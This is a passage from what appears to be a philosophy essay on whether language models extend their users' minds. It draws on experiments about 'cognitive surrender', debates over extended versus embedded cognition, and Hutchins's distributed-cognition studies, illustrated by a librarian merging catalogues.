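Several recent experiments suggest that people do little to check a language model's answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Participants took an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems where the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly.

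Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without a chatbot when its answer was correct, and 15 points less accurate when its answer was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Kyle Orland, in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reports that across the three experiments participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* puts the acceptance rate at 80 per cent.

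Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands a limited task to a tool such as a calculator. A person who surrenders stops evaluating and adopts the model's judgement as her own. Apart from its disapproving name, surrender is very close to automatic endorsement.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured whether people answered at all. In five experiments, 3,132 participants faced hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Each participant got six questions and could decline any of them. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get wrong. In one experiment they replaced the live model with prewritten wrong answers, and in the last one the advice appeared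 without participants asking for it. In the conditions with stakes, a correct answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and declining cost nothing.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prepared answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no stakes | 17% | 1% |
| 2: stakes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no stakes | 32% | 2% |
| 3: stakes, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
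| 4: advice shown automatically, no stakes | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, stakes | 39% | 7% |

In the third experiment, with no money at stake, people without AI answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly and people with it 11 per cent. When money was at stake, people with AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose to 16 per cent, still below the 27 per cent of people without AI. The second experiment also measured confidence. With nothing at stake, access to AI raised it from about 30 to 76 on the researchers' scale.

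Marcoccia and colleagues say that because the advice was usually wrong, sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain these results. This seems too strong, because whether it is sensible to delegate depends on what a person has reason to expect. The participants didn't know that somebody had picked questions to make the model fail, and they may have had good experiences with chatbots elsewhere. When the researchers tried three stronger models, all of them failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. So we can't learn much from the accuracy figures about how people would do with a good model on ordinary questions. The results on declining are more informative, since nearly everybody stopped using that option, which had been quite popular.

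They also bear directly on the coupling conditions. Clark and Chalmers say that if a person often answers relevant questions with "I don't know" without consulting a resource, then the resource is less clearly part of her system of beliefs. By this sign, the participants were closely coupled to a chatbot the experimenters had given them a few minutes earlier, whereas Otto's relationship with his notebook took much longer to develop. Either close coupling can form quickly and easily, or a person can show one of its main signs without having it. The second seems more likely, because she may just be ready to believe whatever is on the screen.

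### Learning when to trust

One reply is that the librarian can check some things and not others. Clark (2025) argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* that it is part of our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems, which include resources outside the body. He responds to the problem of trust by saying that people have to learn when to rely on these resources.

We already trust our own memories selectively. Somebody who knows she is bad at remembering dates looks them up, but doesn't look up her own address. The librarian could similarly learn to endorse the model's answers about file formats automatically and to check its handling of reprints. Clark's later wording allows this, since it requires only that she not usually subject the information to critical scrutiny.

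I think this is the best reply a defender of extended cognition has, but it works only if she can tell where the model goes wrong. Heersmink and colleagues doubt that this is easy, because users can't see how a chatbot arrives at its answers, and the answers are easy to read and use, which encourages trust. In March 2023 one of them asked Google Search and ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*. Google correctly gave 1503, and ChatGPT gave 1802. Someone who knew nothing about the painting might have accepted either date.

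Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes closest to testing whether people can learn. Participants received a payment for correct answers and feedback after each item. This helped somewhat, but faulty answers from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy. However, the experiment isn't a fair test of Clark's view. Shaw and Nave randomized whether the chatbot was right, so participants may have had no pattern to learn. A real model's mistakes are more systematic, and the librarian has months to learn them, provided nobody replaces the model in the meantime. In the experiments, participants who trusted AI less, enjoyed effortful thinking more and scored higher on fluid intelligence were less likely to surrender.

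A more radical reply is to drop the requirement of automatic endorsement. José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced the term "AI extender" in 2019. As Margondai and colleagues describe it, a tool can be an extender even if its user checks its output before accepting it. Unlike a notebook or a calculator, an extender adapts and has considerable abilities of its own, which creates particular risks, including dependency, manipulation, and the loss of the user's own skill.

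This avoids the dilemma, since the librarian can check as much as she likes. But automatic endorsement helped distinguish Otto's notebook from a reference book or an adviser. If a resource can extend her mind while she treats its output as a claim to be tested, a defender needs another criterion to exclude the colleague at the next desk. Margondai and colleagues seem to have little interest in finding one. They say the important question is what coupling does to the person and what the coupled system achieves. The answer doesn't depend on whether the two form one cognitive system.

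Oliveira instead adds a condition, which he calls maintainability. The person must keep evaluating whether the outside component is still reliable, trustworthy and accessible, and must be able to remove it if it isn't. He also wants people to be able to switch systems off, and recommends that they delay coupling with AI until they understand it better.

Maintainability addresses the problem of a provider changing a model without the user noticing, but it is hard to combine with automatic endorsement. If the librarian evaluates the model every time she uses it, as Oliveira sometimes suggests, she isn't endorsing its output automatically. She could instead check it now and then, perhaps with a few catalogue entries whose correct treatment she already knows, and trust it in between. That would be good practice, but it seems more like a rule for extending one's mind safely than a condition for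 having extended it. A person's failing memory is still part of her mind, even if she can't tell that it is failing.

### Whether trust and availability mark the boundary

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argues that the "trust and glue" conditions don't give a plausible account of when cognitive processes extend. If he is right, even a model that met every condition might not be part of anybody's thinking.

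Oliveira summarises Aizawa's distinction between three claims that people call extended cognition. On the weak reading, people use aids such as glasses and thermometers to produce cognitive results. On the standard reading, a person's cognitive processing literally extends into the environment. The strong reading adds the conditions of trust and glue. Defenders of embedded cognition can accept the weak reading. Evidence that the librarian uses a model constantly and trusts it supports the weak reading, but it supports the standard one only if trust and availability are relevant to where her thinking takes place.

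One reason to doubt this is that processes in the head can fail the conditions. The Brains Blog's *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes Dotto, an otherwise normal man who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, even though they are always correct. He doesn't automatically endorse the names, but it would be strange to conclude that they don't come from his memory. If distrust doesn't remove a process from a person's mind, the librarian's habit of checking can't by itself show that the model is outside her mind.

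This weakens the dilemma about endorsement, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the conditions to show that a model is part of the cognitive system, because a thing can meet them without doing any thinking. The librarian may glance at the clock on her wall all day, read it without effort and never question it. She is coupled to it about as reliably as Otto is to his notebook, yet most of us would say only that she knows how to find out the time. Clark could answer that the conditions were never meant to be sufficient, and that the clock must also do something we would call cognitive if it happened in the head. But then the parity principle has to separate thinking from other processes, and we can use the conditions only to decide whose thinking it is.

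Attempts to measure coupling run into a similar problem. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest using the mutual information between a person's decisions and a model's, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They also suggest measuring how far the person's conclusions diverge from the model's suggestions. Somebody who copied out every answer would look closely coupled on both measures while contributing almost nothing. These measures therefore can't distinguish a person and model who think as one system from a model that thinks and a person who writes down the results. Telling these apart requires an account of what makes something part of a process and not merely connected to it.

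### The three cases by degree

Even if the conditions don't settle where thinking stops, they may still help describe how closely a person and a model work together. Richard Heersmink treats integration as a matter of degree along several dimensions, so a resource can be well integrated in one respect and poorly in another. In their paper on language models, Heersmink and colleagues discuss trust, the flow of interaction and two kinds of transparency. A system is phenomenologically transparent when the user attends to her task and hardly notices the system, and informationally transparent when she can easily interpret its output. Together with availability and personalisation, discussed above, these give six dimensions for comparing the librarian's three ways of working.

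| Dimension | Lookup | Dialogue | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | High if she asks whenever such a question comes up | High during the afternoon, and afterwards if the model stores what they decided | High for starting the job, but she takes no part while it runs |
| Flow of interaction | One question and one answer | Many turns, each depending on the last | Instructions at the start and a catalogue at the end |
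| Trust | High, since checking would mean looking the fact up elsewhere | Mixed: she accepts the code and inspects the catalogue | High while the job runs, then up to her |
| Phenomenological transparency | High, but only for a moment | High until she finds a mistake | Doesn't arise while the model works alone |
| Informational transparency | High | High for the explanations, low for the code | High for the catalogue, low for the steps that led to it |
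| Personalisation | Little needed | Considerable, since she teaches it the library's rules | Limited to her page of instructions and anything stored earlier |

These scores are rough, and a different librarian would get different ones. There is also no obvious way to add them up, because nobody has shown how much trust makes up for a lack of interaction.

Lookup scores well on trust and transparency, but mostly because so little happens between the librarian and the model. Delegation requires a lot of trust, but so does hiring a contractor, and that doesn't make client and contractor one system. Dialogue offers the strongest support for treating the librarian and the model that way, if any of the three cases does, because they affect each other repeatedly and the model comes to reflect what she has taught it. It scores lower on trust because she keeps checking the catalogue for errors. If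 she had stopped checking, the pair would have scored higher for integration, but the donated reprint would have stayed wrongly merged with the ordinary edition.

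## Part of the system, or only connected to it

Clark and Chalmers also argue directly that when a person and something outside her jointly drive her behaviour, as in Tetris, the outside resource is part of her thinking. In Menary's account of the argument, removing the resource would make her less competent, just as removing part of her brain would. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the whole coupled process counts as cognitive.

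The step about removal is easy to test, and studies of uplift already measure roughly what people would lose without a model. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Hernández-Orallo and Vold describe an AI extender as so tightly coupled to a person that she would lose the enhanced capability without it. In *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger suggests that whether something is part of human cognition could depend on what happens when we remove it.

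But the librarian would also do worse if the electricity failed or if she lost her reading glasses, and the power station is not part of her mind. Comparing the loss to brain damage doesn't rule these cases out. The arteries that supply her brain are inside her head, and she would do much worse without them, but they don't do any thinking. When we count a piece of brain as part of her thinking, we rely on some idea of what it does, as well as on what happens without it.

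A loss may not be necessary either. Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026) argue in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems* that an AI system can extend someone's cognition without improving it. The people in Shaw and Nave's experiments who followed a faulty chatbot would have scored higher without it, but the chatbot could still have been part of their thinking, since a person can also do worse by relying on her own bad memory.

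### Causing thought and being part of it

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, the philosophers Adams and Aizawa argue that defenders of extended cognition regularly describe how closely a person is connected to an object, and then conclude that the object is part of her cognitive apparatus. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, and illustrate it with a joke in which someone asks why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and Clark replies that it was coupled to a mathematician. The same reasoning would make a rock part of a person's memory if she always carried it, used it a lot and trusted it.

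Their biological example shows the flaw in the inference. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle make it contract, so nerve and muscle are closely coupled. But the nerve cells are not part of the muscle, and their release of a chemical signal is not part of the contraction.

In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) accept that logic and the laws of nature may allow thinking to cross the boundary of the body, and argue only that nobody has shown an actual case. They think that to show one, we would need to look at what kind of process goes on in the outside object, and not only at its connections. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they complain that their opponents pay too little attention to this "mark of the cognitive".

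Adams and Aizawa propose underived content as part of the mark of the cognitive. A stop sign means that drivers should stop because people have agreed that it does, so its content is derived. A thought about a tree is about a tree without any such agreement, so its content is underived. They say that such thoughts get their content by satisfying some natural condition, though philosophers disagree about which. On their proposal, a process that involves no underived content is not cognitive. They apply this to Tetris, where the shapes on the screen are the blocks that the player has to turn, not representations of them.

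Clark objects that people can think with conventional symbols. Someone might work out which things belong to both of two groups by picturing two overlapping circles, where the overlap has this meaning by convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains what circles on paper mean, but not what imagined circles mean. Nobody could have had such a mental image before the convention existed, but nobody could have pictured a car before there were cars either. They add that people can agree on what a flag means because they can point to it, but they can't pick out a pattern of brain activity and agree on its meaning.

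On this answer, the words on the librarian's screen have derived content, but the patterns of activity inside the model are more like brain states, because nobody decided what each pattern would mean. The model learned from text full of conventional symbols, but on Adams and Aizawa's reasoning that is a fact about its history, like the invention of the car. The patterns might still lack underived content if they don't meet whatever natural condition it requires. If they have it, the model might be doing some thinking of its own. Otherwise, perhaps only the librarian is thinking. Either way, it remains open whether the librarian and the model make up one system.

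Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains can handle language and recognise faces, whereas personal computers and phones can't, because brains process information on different principles. Language models now handle language, so language no longer works as an example. Models and brains may still use different principles, but researchers have to show this by studying how each one works, rather than infer it from what machines can't do.

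Adams and Aizawa concede that derived and underived representations differ only in how they get their content. Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, concludes from this that the difference isn't important for cognition.

### What the coupling is supposed to explain

Clark (2006) calls the name "coupling-constitution fallacy" useful, but he thinks his critics are asking the wrong question. According to Menary, Clark doesn't claim that coupling makes a notebook cognitive, and he doubts that it makes much sense to call a notebook by itself cognitive or non-cognitive. He wants to know when an object becomes a proper part of a larger cognitive system. A part needn't have the properties of the whole. For example, we don't expect each brain mechanism that supports conscious thought to be conscious itself.

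This means nobody has to say that the pencil thinks, but it doesn't justify the inference that Adams and Aizawa object to. We still need a reason to say that the pencil and the mathematician form a larger system, when the nerve and the muscle don't make up a larger muscle.

Menary replies that the critics wrongly picture coupling as an object influencing a person who already thinks. He distinguishes this one-way influence from cases where inner and outer processes continually constrain each other. Otto's handling of the notebook and the processes in his brain are coordinated in this way, and together they make up the process of remembering. Menary compares them to two layers of an artificial neural network. The input layer doesn't become part of the next layer by being connected to it, but both are parts of the network.

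If we apply the comparison to the librarian, neither she nor the model is part of the other. Both belong to something larger, which is what a defender of the pair needs. But we know the two layers form a network because an engineer built them as one, and we can't assume that the librarian and the model form a single system. *Menary (2006) on Integration and Constitution* (2011), a post on the critics' blog, makes the related complaint that "integration" is a new word for causal coupling, so the step from coupling to constitution still needs an argument.

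Susan Hurley, Don Ross and James Ladyman question the distinction between causing and constituting. Hurley complains that philosophers rely on it without explaining it. Ross and Ladyman say that mature sciences such as physics and economics don't use it, and that drawing it means treating the world as containers with smaller things inside. They give the example of water, whose wetness comes from groups of molecules constantly forming and breaking up, not from a fixed set of parts.

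In *Menary Wants A&A to Give Him a Rope* (2010), Adams and Aizawa answer that the advocates of extended cognition introduced the distinction between influencing thinking and constituting it. I think they are right. Menary himself insists that Clark and Chalmers make a claim about what constitutes thinking, since hardly anyone denies that notebooks influence it. If we gave up the distinction, we would lose the objection to extended cognition, but also the difference between extended and embedded cognition.

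In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher deny that the main argument for extended minds commits the fallacy, but they think the accusation raises a good question about when cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system. They answer that the system must engage in meaningful activity and, as a whole, take responsibility for it. This condition is hard for the librarian and the model to meet. If a donor complains about a missing reprint, the model can produce an apology, but the librarian is the one who has to answer to the donor.

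### The embedded alternative

Rupert, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, thinks we can explain the same cases without extending anyone's mind. He describes someone who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other living thing in the room. This person could compare everything in view with a detailed memory of her face, but it is much easier to look for something moving, since that can only be her. The arrangement of the room saves him a lot of mental work, but we can explain this by saying he exploits the room, without treating it as part of his thinking.

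Similarly, on the embedded account of the librarian's afternoon, she thinks about what counts as the same book, puts the rule into words, reads the model's output, and compares the merged catalogue with what she knows. The model reduces what she has to work out for herself. If this explains the afternoon as well as the extended account does, Rupert would say we should prefer it because it changes less of what we already accept.

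He also criticises the argument that someone's surroundings must be part of her thinking if we can't understand her thinking without studying them. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland, a historian needs to know about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Similarly, we can't understand the librarian's messages without reading the model's replies. Researchers therefore have good reason to record both, but this doesn't settle whether both belong to one mind.

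Rupert's preference for the more conservative view is decisive only if the extended view explains nothing extra. So far psychologists don't seem to have found the extended view very useful. The Communications of the ACM article quotes the researcher Brooke-Wilson as saying that very few people model notebooks as extensions of their owners' minds. Notebooks are a weak test, though, because they don't reply. A long dialogue may be harder to explain by looking at one participant and treating the other as part of the environment.

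For some purposes, it makes little difference whether a system is part of a person's thinking or only supports it from outside. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that, in either case, disrupting a system people actively reason with requires a justification proportionate to the harm.

### Can a pair last for one afternoon?

Rupert also objects that cognitive scientists want to explain how the abilities of a lasting individual develop, such as how a child of five comes to differ from a child of two. If the system were the child plus whatever she was using at the moment, there would be a new system every few minutes, and none would last long enough to develop. He therefore reserves the term "system" for a persisting, integrated set of mechanisms that a person uses across many tasks. Menary quotes him as saying that combinations of people and outside language resources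 are often too short-lived to support abilities such as using language in many different contexts.

The librarian and the model fail this test if they work together for one afternoon, do one job and store nothing. A pair that had worked together for three years on catalogues, budgets and letters to donors would do better. But the provider might replace the model several times in those years, and then only the librarian and a file of stored notes would have lasted throughout.

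Clark and Chalmers would not treat the short duration as an objection. They imagine people in the future plugging extra memory into their brains for a particular job, and say that while the module is in use, the processes involving it are as cognitive as if it had always been there. This seems plausible, but the module is added to a person who existed before and will exist afterwards. The example therefore supports the claim that the librarian's mind grew for an afternoon better than the claim that a new thing, the pair, came into existence.

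Menary answers Rupert with the example of a spider and its web. The web is short-lived, but the spider uses it to catch prey, and he counts the two together as the system that catches prey. When the web breaks, the spider keeps its capacity to catch prey because it can make another. Menary distinguishes this lasting capacity from the particular occasions when the spider exercises it. Similarly, Otto has a lasting capacity to build up and use his notebook, even though he consults it only now and then.

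However, the example counts against attributing the capacity to the pair. If the capacity survives when there is no web, then the spider has it, and the spider-with-web is only the spider using that capacity. The librarian would likewise have a lasting capacity to solve cataloguing problems by starting conversations with models, which supports "the librarian can do it using the model". The parallel is also incomplete, because a spider makes its own web, while the librarian makes only the conversation and depends on a company for the model.

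Still, Rupert's test is for cognitive systems, and something can have an ability without lasting long. A soap bubble can reflect light, though it lasts only a few seconds. If the librarian and the model would have reliably merged other catalogues that afternoon, the pair might have had the capability then, even if the pair was too short-lived to be of interest in developmental psychology.

### Changing the part and engaging the whole

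Philosophers of science have a more practical way to separate parts from surroundings. It comes from Carl Craver's work on mechanisms, and *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* describes how David Kaplan (2012) applied it to the dispute about extended minds, hoping to break the stalemate. The criterion is mutual manipulability. Something is part of a mechanism if two things are true:

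1. When we change the part, the behaviour of the whole changes.
2. When we change what the whole is doing, the behaviour or state of the part changes.

The argument about removal uses only the first half. The second half lets us exclude the clock on the librarian's wall. If someone stops the clock, she will be late for a meeting, but the clock runs the same way whether she is planning her day or eating lunch.

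To test the first half on the dialogue about catalogues, an experimenter could run many sessions with comparable catalogues. In half the sessions, the experimenter would secretly delete the donor rule from the model's input after the librarian has explained it. The experimenter would mainly measure how many donated reprints the final catalogue keeps separate, but should also count extra turns, because the librarian might notice the problem and explain the rule again. We would learn more from this than from switching the model off, because the librarian would still have a fluent assistant and would lack only what the two of them had established.

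In the second half, the experimenter would keep the model the same and change the job. Some sessions would require keeping the library's donated reprints separate, and others would require merging every reprint. The experimenter would now measure the model, by checking whether its programs distinguish donated books from the rest only when the job requires it. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity could also check whether that activity reflects the difference.

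Developers normally keep a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, fixed while people use it. So if "the model" means the mathematical function, as it does for Harding and Sharadin, the dialogue doesn't change it. The context does change, because the growing conversation goes back into the function each time, and this changes the activity inside the model and the text it produces.

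A frozen model can therefore meet the second half of the criterion, which requires only a change in the part's behaviour or state. Brain regions can also become active during a task without being rewired. But the change occurs only in this run of the model, with this conversation in its context. The same parameters could be serving another library at the same moment without being affected by the donor rule. So if anything forms a system with the librarian, it is the running conversation rather than the general-purpose model that a laboratory tests. The conversation disappears when she closes it unless something stores it.

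A short proposal, *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, applies mutual manipulability to people and AI. Researchers would change the model's memory, context or training and see whether the person's reasoning changes, and would also change the person's goals or prompts and see whether the model's outputs and internal dynamics change. A person and an AI system would count as an extended cognitive system if they influence each other and are also highly integrated, with integration assessed on eight dimensions taken from Heersmink. The proposal suggests several measures, such as graphs of the reasoning and changes in meaning over the conversation, but reports no data and doesn't say how much integration is enough.

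The design also misapplies mutual manipulability, which compares a part with a whole, by putting the person in the place of the whole. If changing the model affects her and changing her affects the model, we learn only that the two influence each other, as two people who argue by letter also do. To apply the criterion properly, researchers need to measure what the person and the model achieve together, as in the count of separate reprints.

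Even the proper version of the test is easy to pass. A calculator passes, because breaking one of its keys makes the librarian's sums come out wrong, and giving her a different sum changes what it displays. A human colleague would pass too. The test is this easy because an experimenter has to choose a whole before testing for its parts. If the whole is "merging two catalogues", the experiment could show that the model is a component of that activity, but not that the activity is one cognitive process or that it belongs to the librarian. *Extended cognition and constitution* (2014) recommends combining accounts of mechanisms with Menary's integration, but we would still first have to identify a cognitive activity to explain.

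*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) separates integration from tool use with a longer list of requirements. The two sides must adapt to each other and be causally coupled, and there must be functional equivalence. The paper derives five testable predictions and claims that the preconditions are already observable in deployed AI systems. Only a quite strict equivalence requirement would exclude the calculator, and we would then have to decide again how closely an outside process must match an inner one.

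### Continuous feedback

Another approach is to look at how the two sides influence each other over time. Clark calls the important pattern continuous reciprocal causation, which Menary explains as one system continuously affecting another while being affected by it. In Clark's example of two dancers, each dancer's movements depend on her own brain and body and on her partner's movements, which change in response to hers.

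Orestis Palermos uses this sort of feedback, as dynamical systems theory describes it, as a criterion for a single system. The idea is easiest to see in a pair of equations. Let *x* be the state of one dancer and *y* the state of the other:

> dx/dt = f(x, y)
>
> dy/dt = g(x, y)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two states change. Each rate depends on both states, so we can't predict what one dancer will do without also predicting what the other will do. For the librarian and her clock, the second equation would be dy/dt = g(y), because the rate at which the clock's state changes depends only on that state. We could predict the clock first and then use the result to predict her.

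The librarian's dialogue is only partly like the dance, because she and the model depend on each other in turns. She writes while the model does nothing, then it writes while she waits or reads. If she goes to lunch, its state stays the same until she comes back. A model that completes her sentences as she types would come closer to simultaneous feedback. We could relax the criterion to allow turns, since a long exchange is also hard to predict from one side alone, but then it would also count two people playing chess by post as one system.

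A dynamical system need not have a single mind. Two dancers may form one such system but still have two minds, and a thermostat and a room form one without any mind. Menary acknowledges that some coupled systems are not cognitive, and says we are supposed to use the parity principle to identify those that are. Feedback can therefore support the claim that the librarian and the model are one system, but whether that system thinks depends on the earlier argument about roles, which was weakest for work she could not have done herself.

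### Does autonomy end extension?

When a person delegates a task and the model works on it alone overnight, there is little feedback of any kind. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, associate extension with non-autonomous AI systems that people use as cognitive tools. They place extenders on a scale between external systems only loosely coupled to a person and processes she has internalised so fully that she no longer needs the tool. On this view, a model seems to become less suitable as an extender as it becomes more autonomous.

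Cassinadri and Bianchini disagree. They argue that a system can be autonomous and still extend someone's cognition, and they distinguish three relationships between a person and an AI system, using an existing classification of cognitive artifacts:

- In complementary use, the artifact supports something that the person could also do without it, as a map supports her sense of direction.
- In constitutive use, the task can't exist without the artifact. Nobody can read without a text.
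- In substitutive use, the artifact does all or most of the work in the person's place, as satellite navigation does for a driver who simply follows its directions.

"Constitutive" here means being part of a process. Something can be necessary for a process without being part of it, as a text is for reading and oxygen is for the librarian's thinking. So even if she couldn't have merged the catalogues without the model, Adams and Aizawa's question would remain.

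Which of the three relationships holds also depends on how someone uses the device. A driver who has memorised the route and glances at the navigation system once or twice uses it in a complementary way. The librarian's lookup is complementary if the ISBN fact helps her with a decision she is making herself. Her dialogue is mixed, because the model takes over the programming while she supplies and refines the rules. Delegation is mostly substitutive, because the model merges files that she could have merged by hand, though slowly.

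She would also lose the most here if the model were removed. If it disappears during the night, she will have no catalogue in the morning. If she has delegated such jobs for years, she may be out of practice at doing them by hand, which will make the loss greater. The loss can therefore grow while the interaction shrinks, which is another reason not to use the loss to measure how far a person and a model form one system.

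Mutual manipulability gives a more useful answer about delegation if we separate two kinds of autonomy. One is the ability to choose the next step without help. This needn't end extension, since much of what happens in a person's own brain also happens without her directing it. A very capable model could still work in close dialogue with the librarian and change course whenever she changed her mind. The other kind is working for a long time without any exchange. During those hours nothing she thinks or does reaches the model, so the second half of the criterion fails for the pair. It still holds between the model and its harness, because the harness's tools and stored logs change with each step of the job and affect the next one.

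Developers could restore some of the connection by having the model pause for her input on doubtful cases, or by letting her send corrections while it works. Delegation would then be more like dialogue, even if the model could finish alone just as well.

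## Distributed cognition: taking the whole activity as the unit

The arguments so far have been about whether the librarian's thinking includes the model. Distributed cognition starts instead with the whole job, such as merging two catalogues, and describes the computation that people and objects carry out together as information passes between them.

The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed this method aboard US Navy ships in the 1980s. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he recalls that he had set out to study how individuals think at work. He saw how much of the thinking was spread across the crew only after his first study period at sea.

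### From landmark to chart

When a navy ship is near land, its crew has to mark its position on a chart every few minutes. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* gives a simplified account of how the team on Hutchins's ship did this. Two sailors each look at a known landmark through a telescopic sight and read off its direction, or bearing. They report the bearings by telephone to a third sailor, who writes them in a log. A fourth, the plotter, draws a line on the chart for each bearing and marks the ship's position where the lines cross.

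A bearing starts as the angle of a sight and becomes a number on a scale, a few spoken words, an entry in the log, and finally a pencil line. Hutchins calls this the propagation of representational state: a representation of the bearing passes from one medium to another and changes form on the way. Each step is trivial for the sailor who does it, but in the right order the steps compute the ship's position.

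In practice the plotter uses three lines. Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that two lines give a position and the third lets the plotter check it. The three lines form a small triangle, and an error in one bearing makes it bigger. They watched teams on several ships and found that the teams made a surprising number of errors but caught and corrected virtually all of them. Someone who tested the sailors one at a time would have expected much worse charts.

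### How a cockpit remembers

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins applies the same method to the landing of an MD-80, a mid-sized passenger jet. As the plane slows, the crew has to extend flaps and slats, which change the shape of the wing so that it still produces enough lift. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight, so the crew has to work out the speeds for each landing and have them ready for later, when there is much more to do.

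About half an hour before landing, the pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight from a display and opens a booklet of cards at the matching page. In Hutchins's illustrations, the display shows 121,600 pounds and the card is for 122,000. The card gives 227 knots as the minimum speed with flaps and slats retracted, 177 with only the slats extended, and 128 as the landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees. The same pilot puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the other pilot repeats them. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of an airspeed dial to those speeds. Later, when the needle gets close to a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next wing setting.

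Hutchins thinks the bugs change the pilot's task without improving the pilot's memory. Without bugs, a pilot has to recall a speed, read the dial and compare the two numbers, whereas with them the pilot only has to see how close the needle is to a marker. It is the cockpit as a whole that remembers the speeds, in the sense that it creates a representation of them, saves it, and later uses it to organise what happens.

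The orange bug that marks the target speed on final approach shows how far the actual work can differ from the official description. The second pilot must announce any deviation of more than five knots, which sounds like it requires subtraction. But the base of the bug is about ten knots wide, so the pilot can just check whether the needle points to any part of it. An engineer who wrote the specifications for another aircraft's airspeed indicator told Hutchins that the specifications didn't state how wide the base should be.

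Hutchins based this account on an airline's operations manual and on observing more than 100 flights. The account, which he calls "somewhat stylized", describes what happens when a crew follows the procedure. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* treats his study as an advance over research on individual pilots, but argues that it still falls short of describing the cockpit as a system.

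### A system without an owner

On the extended view, Otto's notebook is part of Otto's mind, so the extended system is centred on one person. Blomberg points out that Hutchins's systems usually have no such centre. When one sailor taking bearings replaces another, the team computes the ship's position in the same way as before, and the whole computation belongs to nobody on the bridge. Hutchins can leave open whether the chart is part of anyone's mind, so this part of his work is less threatened by the objection that being coupled to a mind doesn't make something part of it.

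Dropping the owner also changes how we describe the effect of a tool. In the encyclopedia article *Cognition, Distributed*, Hutchins describes a navigator who needs the speed in knots of a ship that has covered 4,000 yards in 7 minutes. The navigator could use algebra, but it is easier to use a nomogram, a sheet with one printed scale each for distance, time and speed. A ruler laid across the known distance and time crosses the speed scale at the answer. The navigator needs skill in reading scales and lining up a ruler, while the navigator and nomogram together do the division. Hutchins warns against confusing the skill needed to use a tool with the computation a person achieves by using it.

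The librarian described a job and inspected a catalogue, both of which she could already do, and between those two steps the model wrote a program. She couldn't program before and didn't learn to, so the model didn't amplify her ability to program.

### Tracing the dialogue

Suppose the library records its gifts in a ledger, with the rule that a donated reprint keeps its own entry. We can trace her afternoon by following this rule.

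| Stage | Where the rule is | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | In her memory and the library's habits | She knows how to treat donated books but has never had to write it down |
| Prompt | Still only in her memory | She asks the model to merge entries for the same book and doesn't mention donors |
| Draft | Missing | The model writes a program that merges entries with matching authors and titles |
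| Check | In her memory, next to the merged catalogue | She looks for a reprint she remembers and sees that it has lost its entry |
| Revision | In her second message, then in the code | She explains the rule and copies in the list of gifts, and the model adds an exception for them |
| Final answer | In the catalogue's entries | Donated reprints are separate, though nothing in the catalogue says why |

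Studying the librarian alone would show that she knows the rule, and studying the model alone would show that it can write a suitable program when given the rule. Neither study would explain why the first catalogue was wrong. The trace explains the error by showing that the rule never got from her memory into her message.

It also explains how she could correct a program she can't read. Running the program turned code into a list of books, which replaced a hard task with an easier one, much as the speed bugs do for pilots.

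A log of the conversation would record only part of this. *Channels and Substrates* (Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher, 2026) says that in a distributed system any boundary between two media is an interface, and that we shouldn't give special status to the one between a person and a computer. The step from the ledger to her message matters as much as the step from her message to the program. If she skips a line while copying the list of gifts, the mistake happens before the model is involved.

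Other features of the afternoon depend on the medium in which the two of them exchange information. By the time she has explained several rules, the early ones have scrolled off the screen. Reddy (2026), in *The Keyhole Effect*, proposes a simple formula for the trouble this causes when people analyse data by chat:

> O = max(0, m − v − W)

Here *m* is the number of things a person needs to keep track of, *v* is the number she can see, and *W* is the number she can hold in mind, which Reddy puts at about four. *O* is the overload. If she needs eight rules and can see one, she is overloaded by three. If the screen keeps four rules in view, the overload falls to zero. Reddy chose these numbers as an illustration, and the formula still needs testing. But it describes a case where the pair might do better even though neither the librarian nor the model changes.

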